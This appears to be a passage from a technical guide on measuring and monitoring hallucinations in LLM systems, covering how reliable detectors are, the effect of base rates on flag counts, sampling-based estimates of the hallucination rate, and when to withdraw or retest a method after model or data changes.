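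Their test may still be easier than real use, because they made many of the false summaries by pairing a summary with an unrelated document. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on both artificial and natural hallucinations, using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most hallucinations and raises few false alarms. One detector, trained separately for each dataset, scored 0.996 on HaluEval, whose false answers a model wrote on request, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two sets of natural hallucinations. On one of these sets, all six detectors did worse when the supplied text was longer than 5,000 characters.

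Checking a detector against a judge model's labels can hide such failures. One detector in the study, a judge model with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.93 against labels from a language model but 0.69 against human labels. The detector and the model that produced the labels are both language models, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

When hallucinations are rare, even a fairly good detector can flag many more faithful answers than hallucinated ones. Quotient Detections caught 93 percent of hallucinations in HalluMix, and its published scores imply that it also flagged about 29 percent of faithful answers. If it performed the same way on traffic with a hallucination rate of 6 percent, it would flag about 33 percent of all answers (0.06 × 93 + 0.94 × 29), and only about one in six of those flags would be correct.

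If the true rate then fell from 6 to 4 percent, the share of flagged answers would fall by only 1.3 percentage points. A slight rise in the false alarm rate, perhaps because answers became longer, could hide the improvement. Developers therefore shouldn't use the share of flagged answers as a measure of the hallucination rate.

They can use the detector to decide where people should look. Each month, graders label a random sample of flagged answers and another of unflagged ones. Then

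hallucination rate = share flagged × error rate among flagged + share unflagged × error rate among unflagged

In the example, this is 0.33 × 17 + 0.67 × 0.6, or about 6 percent. The estimate remains valid if the detector gets worse, but it becomes less precise. The developer should also use the same labels to calculate how many hallucinations the detector misses for each question type.

### When to withdraw or retest

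Before release, the developer should write down which results would lead to switching the method off. One is a higher hallucination rate than the baseline's on questions where errors are dangerous, even if the overall average improves. Another is a new kind of severe error, such as showing one customer a document about another customer. The developer should be able to restore the old version within minutes, without a new release.

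Other changes call for a retest instead:

- The model provider updates the model, or the developer edits its instructions.
- The document collection grows, or a new parser or search method replaces the old one. Retrieval success may then fall below the break-even point.
- The system gains users who write in another language or ask about a new product.
- The judge model or detector changes, which can move the measured rate when the answers are no different.

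Providers can also update their systems without notice. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Lexis+ AI's responses changed during their study, but couldn't tell whether the underlying model or the company's own software had caused the change. A developer who uses a provider's model should choose a fixed version if one is available, and run a silent trial of the next version before switching.

After a model update, a method that used to reduce hallucinations can start to increase them without changing the monitored hallucination rate. For example, the old model might hallucinate on 6 percent of requests without the method and 4 percent with it, while the new model hallucinates on 3 percent without it and still 4 percent with it, perhaps because the extra documents distract the model. To detect this, the developer has to keep running the baseline on a small random share of requests for as long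 as the method is in use, without showing users its answers, and have people label some of those answers too.
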